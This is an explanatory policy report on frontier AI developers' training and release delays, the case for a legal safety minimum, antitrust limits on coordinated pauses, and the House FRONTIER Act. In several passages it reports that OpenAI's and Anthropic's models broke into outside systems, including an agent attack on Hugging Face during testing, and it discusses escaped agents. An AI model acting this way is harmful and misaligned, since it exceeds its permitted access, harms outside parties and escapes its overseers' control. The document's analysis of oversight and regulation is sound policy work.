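- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

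Of these measures, only the suspension of general releases directly delays a release. Anthropic gave no end date for the suspension. The company had launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so by the end of that month the suspension could not have delayed a newer model for long.

### The delays sorted by cause

The table separates release delays from delays in training or internal use. "Security work" includes extra safety tests and safeguards against misuse, unless the company was reacting to an incident of its own.

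| Delay | What was delayed | Length | Main cause | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3.5, 2024 | Release | No new date given | Unexplained, probably technical or commercial | The missed target |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Release | About three weeks | Security work | Planned week and actual date |
| Mythos, February to June 2026 | Release | About four months | Security work | The restriction from April |
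| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Public release | About two weeks | Government pressure | Both launch dates |
| OpenAI's latest models, summer 2026 | Training | Two weeks | Incident | Little |
| Astra, from 7 August 2026 | Training and internal use | Varied by task | Written plan, soon after an incident | The published threshold |
| Anthropic's unreleased models, summer 2026 | Training | Several weeks | Incident | Little |
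| OpenAI's frontier models, September 2026 | Training and internal use | 11 days | Incident | Little |
| Anthropic's next model, from November 2026 | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Security work | The share prospectus |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, November 2026 | General release | Open-ended | Security work | Whether new models launch |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use in capabilities research | 14 days per model | New voluntary rule | Nothing yet |

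Only the Astra pause resulted from a condition the company had written down beforehand, and that pause delayed internal work. No company attributed any of the five late releases to a condition in a safety plan. Incidents caused most of the interruptions to training.

The list is incomplete because companies choose which delays to announce. If a plan made a company wait four extra days for a test result, nobody outside would normally hear about it, so plans could have caused more than one delay. Companies also have an interest in publicising restraint that makes them look responsible, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares when they disclosed their summer pauses. The announced delays may therefore look more impressive than they were.

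The 14-day wait could provide better evidence in future. Anthropic has now stated the rule in advance, so someone with access to its systems could compare the date each model finished training with the date staff first used it for capabilities research. As techtrenches.dev points out, Amodei does not say that anyone will check this or publish a log, and Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could in principle check the dates.

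### Whether the six-week delay was real and costly

Before Amodei's essay, Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had postponed pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that such delays could cost it revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

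The blogger at techtrenches.dev treats this as the same delay and objects that Anthropic presented it to investors as a risk and then, after the shares had begun trading, to everyone else as leadership on safety. The earlier disclosure weakens any claim that the November announcement was new. But the prospectus also makes the delay more believable, because a company can be held legally liable for a false statement to investors. The blogger accepts this and believes Anthropic did move something. Anthropic is still the only source for the original November date, and outsiders will not be able to see when pretraining starts.

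The second objection is that Anthropic kept releasing products. It released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for a slowdown, and launched two more models ten days before its shares began trading. These launches are consistent with the delay, since Anthropic would have trained those models earlier. A model whose pretraining starts in January can't reach customers until later in 2027, so any effect on a release will appear only then. Anthropic could make up the lost time by shortening a later stage, and if it shortened the safety tests, the delay might leave the released model less well tested.

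We can't infer what investors thought of the delay from Anthropic's share price. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, but a major index was adding the company at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy.

The most serious objection is that the delay would do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone them by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the model probably understates the effect slightly. The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay and its staff can keep improving their methods, so the run that starts in January may be better than the one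 they would have started in November.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would be almost half of that lead.

Amodei and Lifland are describing different things, so both could be right. A company could launch its next model six weeks late and lose customers to a rival, while more distant milestones, such as AI that fully automates AI research, were delayed by only a few days. In that case Anthropic would lose considerable business for a very small reduction in danger. If its other research made up most of the lost time, however, it would lose less business than Amodei suggests. Both figures are estimates. Amodei has an interest in presenting the sacrifice as large, and Lifland's estimate depends on a model of how AI research will accelerate.

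By the same model, the less noticed 14-day wait could have several times the effect of the six-week delay, because it would apply to every new AI model. If Anthropic kept the wait throughout a period in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

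### Whether any rival slowed in response

Amodei believes that good practices spread from one company to another, which he calls a "race to the top". He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own strategy, and it concerns practices that a rival can adopt without losing time. A rival would lose time by delaying a release, so delays may not spread in the same way.

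OpenAI and Anthropic had each recently discovered that their own models had broken into outside systems, which is enough to explain why both companies paused over the summer. OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August and Anthropic announced its own about two weeks later, but Anthropic was not necessarily following OpenAI. Its pause had already lasted several weeks when it became public, so it may well have begun before OpenAI's announcement. Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", though both companies had reason to pause without it.

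Meta, meanwhile, appeared to be going faster. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies in August. No other major developer is known to have stopped a training run because OpenAI or Anthropic had done so. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, but agreement looked difficult. OpenAI paused again later that month, again in response to its own agents' behaviour.

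OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's November essay. In it, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman acknowledged that the September pause had been a competitive disadvantage. They wrote that OpenAI did not know whether its rivals were following comparable standards. They asked every frontier developer to commit to keeping people in control of AI, but did not announce a delay to match Anthropic's.

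By 5 December no rival was known to have announced one either. Less than a week had passed since the essay, although competitors could have read about the postponed training in the October prospectus. They also could not verify Anthropic's original schedule and will not be able to see when its training begins, so they had little to respond to. The formal models of the race suggest that restraint is fragile under these conditions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step, but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of separate decisions to slow down.

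## How to weigh the case for and against a legal minimum

A legal minimum would replace some of these separate decisions with a standard that every covered developer must meet. People disagree about it partly because they have different standards in mind. Some want the law to require certain tests before release, while others want it to limit how fast companies may build more capable models. An argument against required testing may have little force against a speed limit, and vice versa.

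### Protecting careful developers from being undercut

In a November post quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, Altman and Brockman argue that developers need shared standards so that progress can continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". They want limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and they want companies to provide evidence of adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

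How much a legal minimum protects a careful developer depends on where legislators set it. Suppose one developer tests a model for 40 days and its rival tests for 10, giving the rival a 30-day advantage. A minimum of 25 days would cut that advantage to 15 days. A minimum of 10 days would not change it, nor would any other rule that only requires what every company already does.

One reply is that careful companies can act without a law. In September, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for legislation, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. But a company that is willing to pause once may not be willing to pause five times. Settling the question would require knowing how many customers, and how much of its technical lead, a developer loses for each week it waits.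 Companies have the sales records needed to calculate the loss of customers, but have not published them.

The argument also assumes that hurried checks miss real dangers, and the evidence for this is better for medicines than for AI. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which aims to decide on most applications within a fixed number of months. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the last two months before the deadline. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for these drugs as for similar drugs approved at other times, and the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

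An odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of the deadline drugs were withdrawn if 2% of the other drugs were. The estimate is very imprecise because withdrawals are rare, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern in a larger follow-up in 2012.

This is decent evidence that a fixed date can make a safety review worse. It also applies to a developer that has announced a launch date and is still testing. The FDA has no rivals, and the law created its deadline, so this does not show that competition causes the hurry. A legal minimum that gave a government office 30 days to review each model could repeat the problem, but a rule that set a minimum testing time with no maximum would avoid it.

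### Developers that promise nothing

A legal minimum would also cover companies that break voluntary promises or never make them. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed agreements such as the White House Accord but argued that a single company backing out of its promises is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Dave Karpf, who studies technology companies' manifestos, doubts that the industry should police itself at all. His *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) calls the current race for market share and investors' money a recipe for the worst outcomes and notes that Amodei's own company is winning it.

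A law can make every developer file a document, but it is harder to make an unwilling developer do the work behind it. That is why Mowshowitz worries that companies could game required risk reports. The case for a legal minimum is therefore stronger for duties that an outsider can check, such as giving independent testers access for a set number of days, than for duties to write about risk. The overall case would be weaker if developers that promise little turned out to protect their models about as well as those that promise more. Giving the same outside testers equal access to every company's models would show whether they do.

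### Whether reputation can raise standards

Amodei's "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices, is the main argument that standards can rise without a law. He thinks customers and the media sometimes pressure companies in the same way recruits do. He stresses that the phrase does not mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He also admits a tension in the strategy, because a leading company has more influence over the others but speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead.

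The best recent example is embedded evaluators. Anthropic promised in September to accept them, and OpenAI then made a similar promise. Mowshowitz gives both companies credit but reports that the evaluators have not received all the access an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets. The practice therefore spread within months, but in a weaker form than Anthropic had described.

Amodei wants legislation as well as the Race to the Top, and writes in the same essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Reputation probably works best for practices that cost little and that outsiders can see. Anthropic's training delay was expensive and hard to verify, and no rival is known to have matched it. If other companies adopt its 14-day wait and let outsiders check the dates, the case for leaving costly practices to reputation will be much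 stronger.

The chemical industry tried something similar on a larger scale. After the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the US trade association created Responsible Care, a set of codes on safety and pollution that its members had to adopt. Members that ignored the codes faced no explicit penalties. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed more than 3,000 American chemical plants over about a decade. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

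Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, compared members' plants with statistically similar plants owned by non-members, using data from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. One explanation is that a respected label protects a company from criticism whether or not the company changes anything. The association later required members to have outside certification.

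Responsible Care resembles the White House and Seoul commitments, which also had no penalties. It is a poorer guide to how companies covered by SB 53 will behave, because California can fine them for breaking their own published plans. Frontier AI also has far fewer companies than the chemical industry, and many more people watch each one, so it is easier to notice when a company ignores its promises.

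Researchers could compare chemical plants only because a federal statute made the plants report their toxic releases each year. AI developers report nothing as uniform, which also strengthens the case for a law. For reputation to work, customers and recruits need comparable facts about each company, and a law may be the only way to get them from companies that would look bad.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree on release dates

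Suppose two developers plan to launch in March but agree to wait until June so both can finish their safety tests. Their customers lose three months of better products and price competition. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between rivals to limit what they sell is a classic example.

Courts judge such agreements in two main ways. Under the "rule of reason", a court weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Other agreements, such as price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, are illegal "per se", which means that the court condemns them without this weighing. If a court treated a joint delay as illegal per se, the companies' safety reasons would probably not protect them, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The firm adds that wording matters, because a promise to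 slow down together looks much worse to a court than a joint investment in safety research by companies that each set their own timetable.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies these rules to four ways of arranging a pause after a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, all proposed earlier by Alaga and Schuett.

| Arrangement | Who decides to pause | Antitrust risk |
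|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | Each developer, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Contract between developers | All of them, when any one's model fails | Considerable; a court could find it illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each developer promises the same auditor to pause when any developer's model fails | Still serious, but with a better argument for the rule of reason |
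| Legal requirement | The legislature or a regulator | None for complying |

The shared auditor does not remove the problem, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's product. A court might decline to apply the per se rule to a new kind of arrangement, but a company could not be sure of that in advance. Private plaintiffs can sue as well as the government. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI development. Their complaint is based on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver.

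Officials reply that companies can already do most useful safety work together. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that genuine work on safety and security needs no exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

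These replies are convincing for sharing discovered flaws, incident reports and test methods, but weaker for discussing release timing. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* places discussions of release dates and the pace of innovation much closer to the legal limit. The agencies could issue guidance on what they would tolerate, but it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

A legal minimum avoids the antitrust problem without an exemption. If a statute required 20 days of outside testing, each developer would comply on its own and choose its own launch date. The statute would not let developers agree to wait 60 days instead. The strength of the antitrust argument for a law therefore depends on how much developers need to coordinate their timing. If each would slow down only when the others do, they need a government to set the rule. The argument adds little if they mostly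 need to share information.

### Compliance costs and established companies

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that AI companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar criticism. Established companies can spread the fixed cost of compliance over much larger revenues. A €400,000 compliance bill is 10% of a start-up's €4 million budget, but 0.01% of the budget of a company that spends €4 billion.

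The published estimates of compliance costs don't fit frontier models well. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total expense, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. The 17% figure dates from 2021, before legislators added the Act's rules for general-purpose models. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* calls estimates of this kind "notoriously unreliable". It had three chatbots act as compliance officers and estimate the hours that two sets of rules would take, and they consistently predicted much higher costs. The comparison doesn't show which estimates are right.

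An actual investigation gives a better idea of what an audit might cost. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 of AI model usage in METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion. That is 0.08% of $500 million, the revenue above which the state laws require a plan. The figure leaves out staff time, and a regular audit would differ from an inquiry into one incident. But even ten times that amount would be less than 1% of revenue for the smallest company required to have a plan.

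Some safeguards cost much more, such as OpenAI's new monitoring, which uses a lot of computing power. But this kind of cost grows with the company, because a small developer runs smaller or fewer models, so it gives incumbents less of an advantage than a fixed fee would.

The usual answer to Ferguson is to exempt small companies. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wants requirements for "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier but not for start-ups. Legislators still have to set a threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks objected in November to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. He put it at about 100 times below leading models and warned that it would burden smaller developers.

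His comparison is doubtful, given Kaplan's disclosure about the compute behind Claude models. A compute threshold high enough to satisfy him could miss some of the best models on the market. A revenue test protects start-ups more reliably, but it exempts a small company with a dangerous model.

Whether a legal minimum favours incumbents depends mainly on what share of the smallest covered company's budget compliance would take. Ferguson's objection is weak if that share is below 1%, but at 10% it is reasonable even if the companies asking for the rules are sincere.

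### Rules written too early

Amodei himself used to make this objection. *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected severe risks but could not tell what form they would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real danger. Amodei relates this to the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws first, hoping the evidence they produced would help legislators write better rules later.

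A bad rule can also give people false reassurance, as Newsom argued in his veto of SB 1047. If a law required five tests and a model passed them all, the public might think it was safe even if it was dangerous in a way the tests didn't measure. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* reports that the trade group Chamber of Progress shares Newsom's doubts about compute thresholds.

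The companies' own plans give this objection some support. Altman said in September that documents such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had focused on releasing finished models and had not covered development (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model. A law modeled on those plans in 2023 would probably have had the same gap. OpenAI could respond within weeks by writing safety cases before large training runs, but a legislature may need years to change a statute.

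Amodei now thinks the risks are definite enough for binding rules, citing the hacking ability of Mythos. He proposes that an outside body test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He compares this to aircraft certification. The comparison has limits because engineers understand why aircraft fail much better than anyone understands why an AI model misbehaves.

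A law can reduce the risk of writing the wrong tests into law by naming the dangers and leaving the tests to an agency that can update them. The agency then has to choose the right tests, so it needs staff who understand the models. One could estimate how serious the risk is by taking the tests that experts recommended in, say, 2024 and counting how many of the incidents of 2026 they would have caught. If they would have caught most of them, a two-year-old rule would still be worth having. If they would have caught few, a disclosure law that is revised often would be safer than fixed tests.

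### Whether American rules would hand the lead to China

President Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up. The R Street Institute, a think tank, cites competition with China in arguing that Congress should override state AI laws or pause new regulation altogether. A US law cannot bind a developer in China that does not sell in the United States, so in principle every day of required delay could shorten the American lead.

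How much this matters depends on the size of the lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei, in his November essay, wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also estimates that rivals, especially states, can match frontier abilities within months. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, particularly in terms of whether China could advance the frontier itself rather than just follow.

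If the lead is six to twelve months, a minimum of 20 business days of outside testing would take up 8% to 15% of it. Each launch would come four weeks later than otherwise, but the gap between launches would stay the same because a developer can build the next model while outsiders test the last.

A limit on using new models to build their successors is different because its effect can accumulate. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model may work on later ones. Over three generations, the waits would total six to nine months, enough to use up a six-month lead. Progress could be delayed by less than that, since other research would continue during each wait. Still, the China objection is much more serious for limits on pace than for testing before release.

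Amodei's answer is to slow China down as well, by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off Chinese access to American data centres and acting against distillation. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes the other main option, an agreement with China, and notes that Amodei proposes both. The two may conflict, because a country is less likely to trust a partner that restricts its chip supply. The White House has taken a first step towards cooperation by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

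A legal minimum that required American companies to secure their model weights could also protect their lead. It would slow Chinese developers down if they advance partly by copying American models or stealing the weights. The objection would be strongest if Chinese companies were closing the gap through their own research and a US rule delayed every new generation of American models by months. Measuring the gap regularly on the same tests, before and after a rule took effect, would show whether that was happening.

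### Whether liability is enough

A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes already has a reason to be careful. According to Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*, the libertarian writer Adam Thierer wants governments to enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair with very different politics, has also argued that existing laws can deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Liability adapts to new dangers without a new statute, and it leaves the choice of safeguards to the company, which knows its models best.

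Liability works poorly for disasters that cause more damage than the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $300 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $3 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $30 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $3 billion. Liability therefore gives it at most a tenth of the incentive it should have to avoid the risk. Victims must also prove that the model caused the harm and that the company failed to take reasonable care, which could be difficult if criminals used the model along with other tools.

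Legislators may weaken liability too. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed, Part II* points out that the United States severely limited the liability of companies behind earlier foundational technologies, such as railroads, for other people's misuse of their products. Amodei opposes doing that for AI. He wants regulation as well as liability, and he does not think following the rules should protect a company from being sued.

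Liability may well be enough for ordinary harms, such as a chatbot's bad advice. California's suit against OpenAI should give some indication of how courts treat harm from escaped agents, although it rests on public nuisance and unfair competition law. If insurers would cover a developer for its largest plausible accident, the premium would show the company roughly what its risk costs. If no insurer would, liability alone would leave much of that risk with the public.

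### Spending the effort on resilience instead

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to become widely available whatever the leading companies do. They want a broad set of defences against AI's risks, of which making models safe is only one. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences. RAND (2026) also recommends making resilience the central goal of AI policy. This could mean repairing vulnerable software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA, measures that help no matter whose model an attacker uses.

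The essay in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, applies this view to release restrictions. It argues that if these delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months, governments would have to keep extending them, first to open-weight models and then perhaps to researchers. The essay treats an intervention as more extraordinary when it targets harm that has not yet happened, restricts companies because of what other people might do with their products, or bypasses the normal legislative process.

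By that standard, a testing requirement passed by Congress would be fairly mild. The essay accepts that evaluation before release, done well, could give defenders more time, and it is much more critical of licensing. Resilience is therefore a strong argument against relying on a legal minimum but a weaker one against having it, unless resilience and the legal minimum compete for the same money or political attention.

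Resilience also helps less when the danger starts inside the developer. A hospital can patch its software before criminals get a new model, but it will have no warning if a model escapes during a test. For misuse, the choice depends on how long rivals take to reproduce a dangerous ability and how long defenders take to prepare for it. If rivals need six months and defenders need four, a short required delay may be enough. If defenders need three years, no plausible delay will be long enough, and most of the effort should go into helping them prepare faster.

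## How to choose what a legal minimum should contain

A developer could comply with much of what Congress is now considering without delaying its launch. The proposals draw on five designs: a duty to publish, a penalty for developers that break their own plans, minimum content that an outside auditor checks, a power to block a release, and a limit on the pace of development. The choice among them depends on whether the aim is better testing before release or slower development.

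### The two House bills

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 as a 269-page discussion draft. On 23 July they introduced its core safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post, describes seven weeks as fast for Congress on any subject.

The June draft and the July bill would both require large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan. Both set fines of up to $1 million per violation and count each day a violation continues as a separate violation. The comparison below draws on the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), and the July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

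| | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a plan | Developers above 10^26 operations with more than $500 million in revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Audit of whether the developer follows its plan | Every six months | Every year |
| Check of whether the plan is good enough | Every six months | At least every six months, but only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
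| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency power to stop a model | Not in the official summary | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| State laws it would displace | Laws that specifically regulate model development, for three years | New duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, with no end date |

The new coverage rule matters most for well-funded companies with modest revenue. A developer with $200 million in yearly revenue doesn't need a plan under the state laws, however large its model. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would need one if it had also spent $1 billion on AI in three years. A laboratory with almost no revenue would still be exempt, because the bill covers only developers that meet both the spending and revenue thresholds.

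Both texts keep the threshold of 10^26 operations, which most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach. The FRONTIER Act would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the threshold by regulation, but not lower it. Developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of ability, so raising the threshold looks like the wrong direction.

Neither text has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors split up the June draft because a single bill might have gone to eight committees. The House Science Committee approved its share of the bills in July, but none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on it in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

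Trahan was still reworking the FRONTIER Act at the end of November. She released a summary of her changes on the 19th but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What would happen to state laws

*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, presents the June draft as a way to "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois safety laws. The draft would apply similar duties nationwide and let state attorneys general help enforce them. It would also displace California's rule that developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of the state's law on watermarking AI-generated content.

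The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws don't separate the development of a model from its use. A state could probably still regulate how a company offers a chatbot to the public, but it might not be able to require changes to how the company trains the chatbot.

The FRONTIER Act has a narrower clause, which Capitol Releases says helped win over AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing. But the clause has no end date. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, told a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith links this remark to the FRONTIER Act, although the three-year limit comes from the June draft. Fiefia's objection is stronger against the FRONTIER Act, because it would bind the states indefinitely.

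States would lose less under the July text than under the June one. The June text's 15-day deadline for incident reports was weaker than New York's 72 hours, which the July bill matches. California's whistleblower protection would probably survive, because it falls outside the three subjects the bill reserves. The larger loss would be the power to add requirements later, such as a minimum testing time if New York's new office wanted one.

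There could also be a gap in the first year. Developers would not need a federal plan until a year after enactment, but the bill does not delay preemption. It bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" without defining "new". If a court decided that the word covered existing state laws, a developer might not need a plan under any American law during that year. If it covered only later laws, SB 53 would stay in force.

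Trahan's rewrite would avoid most of these problems by letting stricter state laws stand. Somebody would still have to decide which law is stricter, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises. A state law with a 24-hour reporting deadline and a maximum fine of $100,000 would be stricter than the federal bill in one respect and weaker in another. Comparing laws one requirement at a time would be easier than ranking whole statutes.

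### What OpenAI and Amodei propose

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework rests mainly on evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports that readers can compare, external audits, and a "procurement gate", which would tie government purchases to the framework's requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that all four rely on methods and documents that do not yet exist. Each duty depends on earlier work that the blueprint does not mention; for example, auditors can't check a model until someone has written a standard to check it against.

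This objection is more to the order of the steps than to the steps themselves. A law could address it by funding the test methods first and starting each duty when its methods are ready, but developers might then have no binding duty for years.

In his November essay, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) give the details:

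1. Companies would assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the access of an employee, much as supervisors do in banks.
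4. After a company trained a significantly more capable model, it would wait before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones.
5. The authorities could block the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed set limits without matching progress in its safeguards.

The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Amodei would allow narrow exceptions for safety and alignment work. InfoCom reports that he also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed.

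### Publication only

A duty to publish works through reputation. If a company tests a model for 10 days while its rival takes 40, it risks its reputation only if customers, recruits or journalists can compare the two figures. The FRONTIER Act would require each transparency report to describe the developer's risk assessments and their results, but not how long the tests took. A report could therefore include everything the Act requires without revealing that a rushed launch had shortened the testing.

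The cost of complying is small, mostly staff time for writing reports and removing trade secrets. It is also easy to comply only on paper, since a developer can describe its methods in general terms and redact the rest. To catch this, a regulator needs to see the redacted material and compare companies. The bill helps with both, because developers would have to send the Under Secretary unredacted copies and publish their reports in a machine-readable format. An official could then notice if one company had skipped a test that the others ran.

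Drafters could make this design much more useful, with almost no extra work, by also requiring developers to publish the date training ended, the dates of each safety test, and any test dropped since the previous model. Outsiders currently lack this information when they try to judge whether competition shortens testing. Even so, publication leaves the decision to the company. In June Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar steps "are not enough".

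### Own-plan enforcement

Fining a company for breaking its own plan makes it more expensive to skip a promised test. The daily fines in the two House texts would add up in a way that California's single fine of up to $1 million may not. A less obvious drawback is that companies move their firmest promises into documents the law does not enforce, and there are already signs of this under SB 53.

A developer can also comply by rewriting the plan. The FRONTIER Act would give it 30 days after a major change to publish a justification, but sets no standard for judging it. A regulator could compare successive versions and ask why the developer removed a test shortly before a launch. The yearly audit would also help, because the auditor would have to describe any major departure from the plan and the company's reasons for it.

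Employees often know about a skipped test long before an auditor does. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill would let anyone confidentially report a critical safety incident, such as a stolen model, but skipping a promised test would not count as one. The June draft protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law, and restoring that section would probably improve enforcement more than raising the fine would.

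### Minimum content with an external audit

A legal minimum, if high enough, removes the advantage a careless developer gains by doing less than its rivals. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety plans and would review them every year. Licensed private bodies, called independent verification organizations, would judge whether the largest developers' plans and practices are adequate.

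The bill defines a developer's safeguards as "adequate" if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $500 billion in expected benefits could therefore carry a 4% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe and pass, because the expected damage is only $400 billion. The more useful a model is, the more danger this test allows. A developer could also pass by making generous estimates of the benefits, which are at least as hard to check as the risks.

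Developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, so they might look for lenient ones. To guard against this, the bill requires a verifier to be independent of the industry and to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. A verifier loses its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned about the problem and recommended a repair. The Under Secretary can also order a new assessment to check an earlier one.

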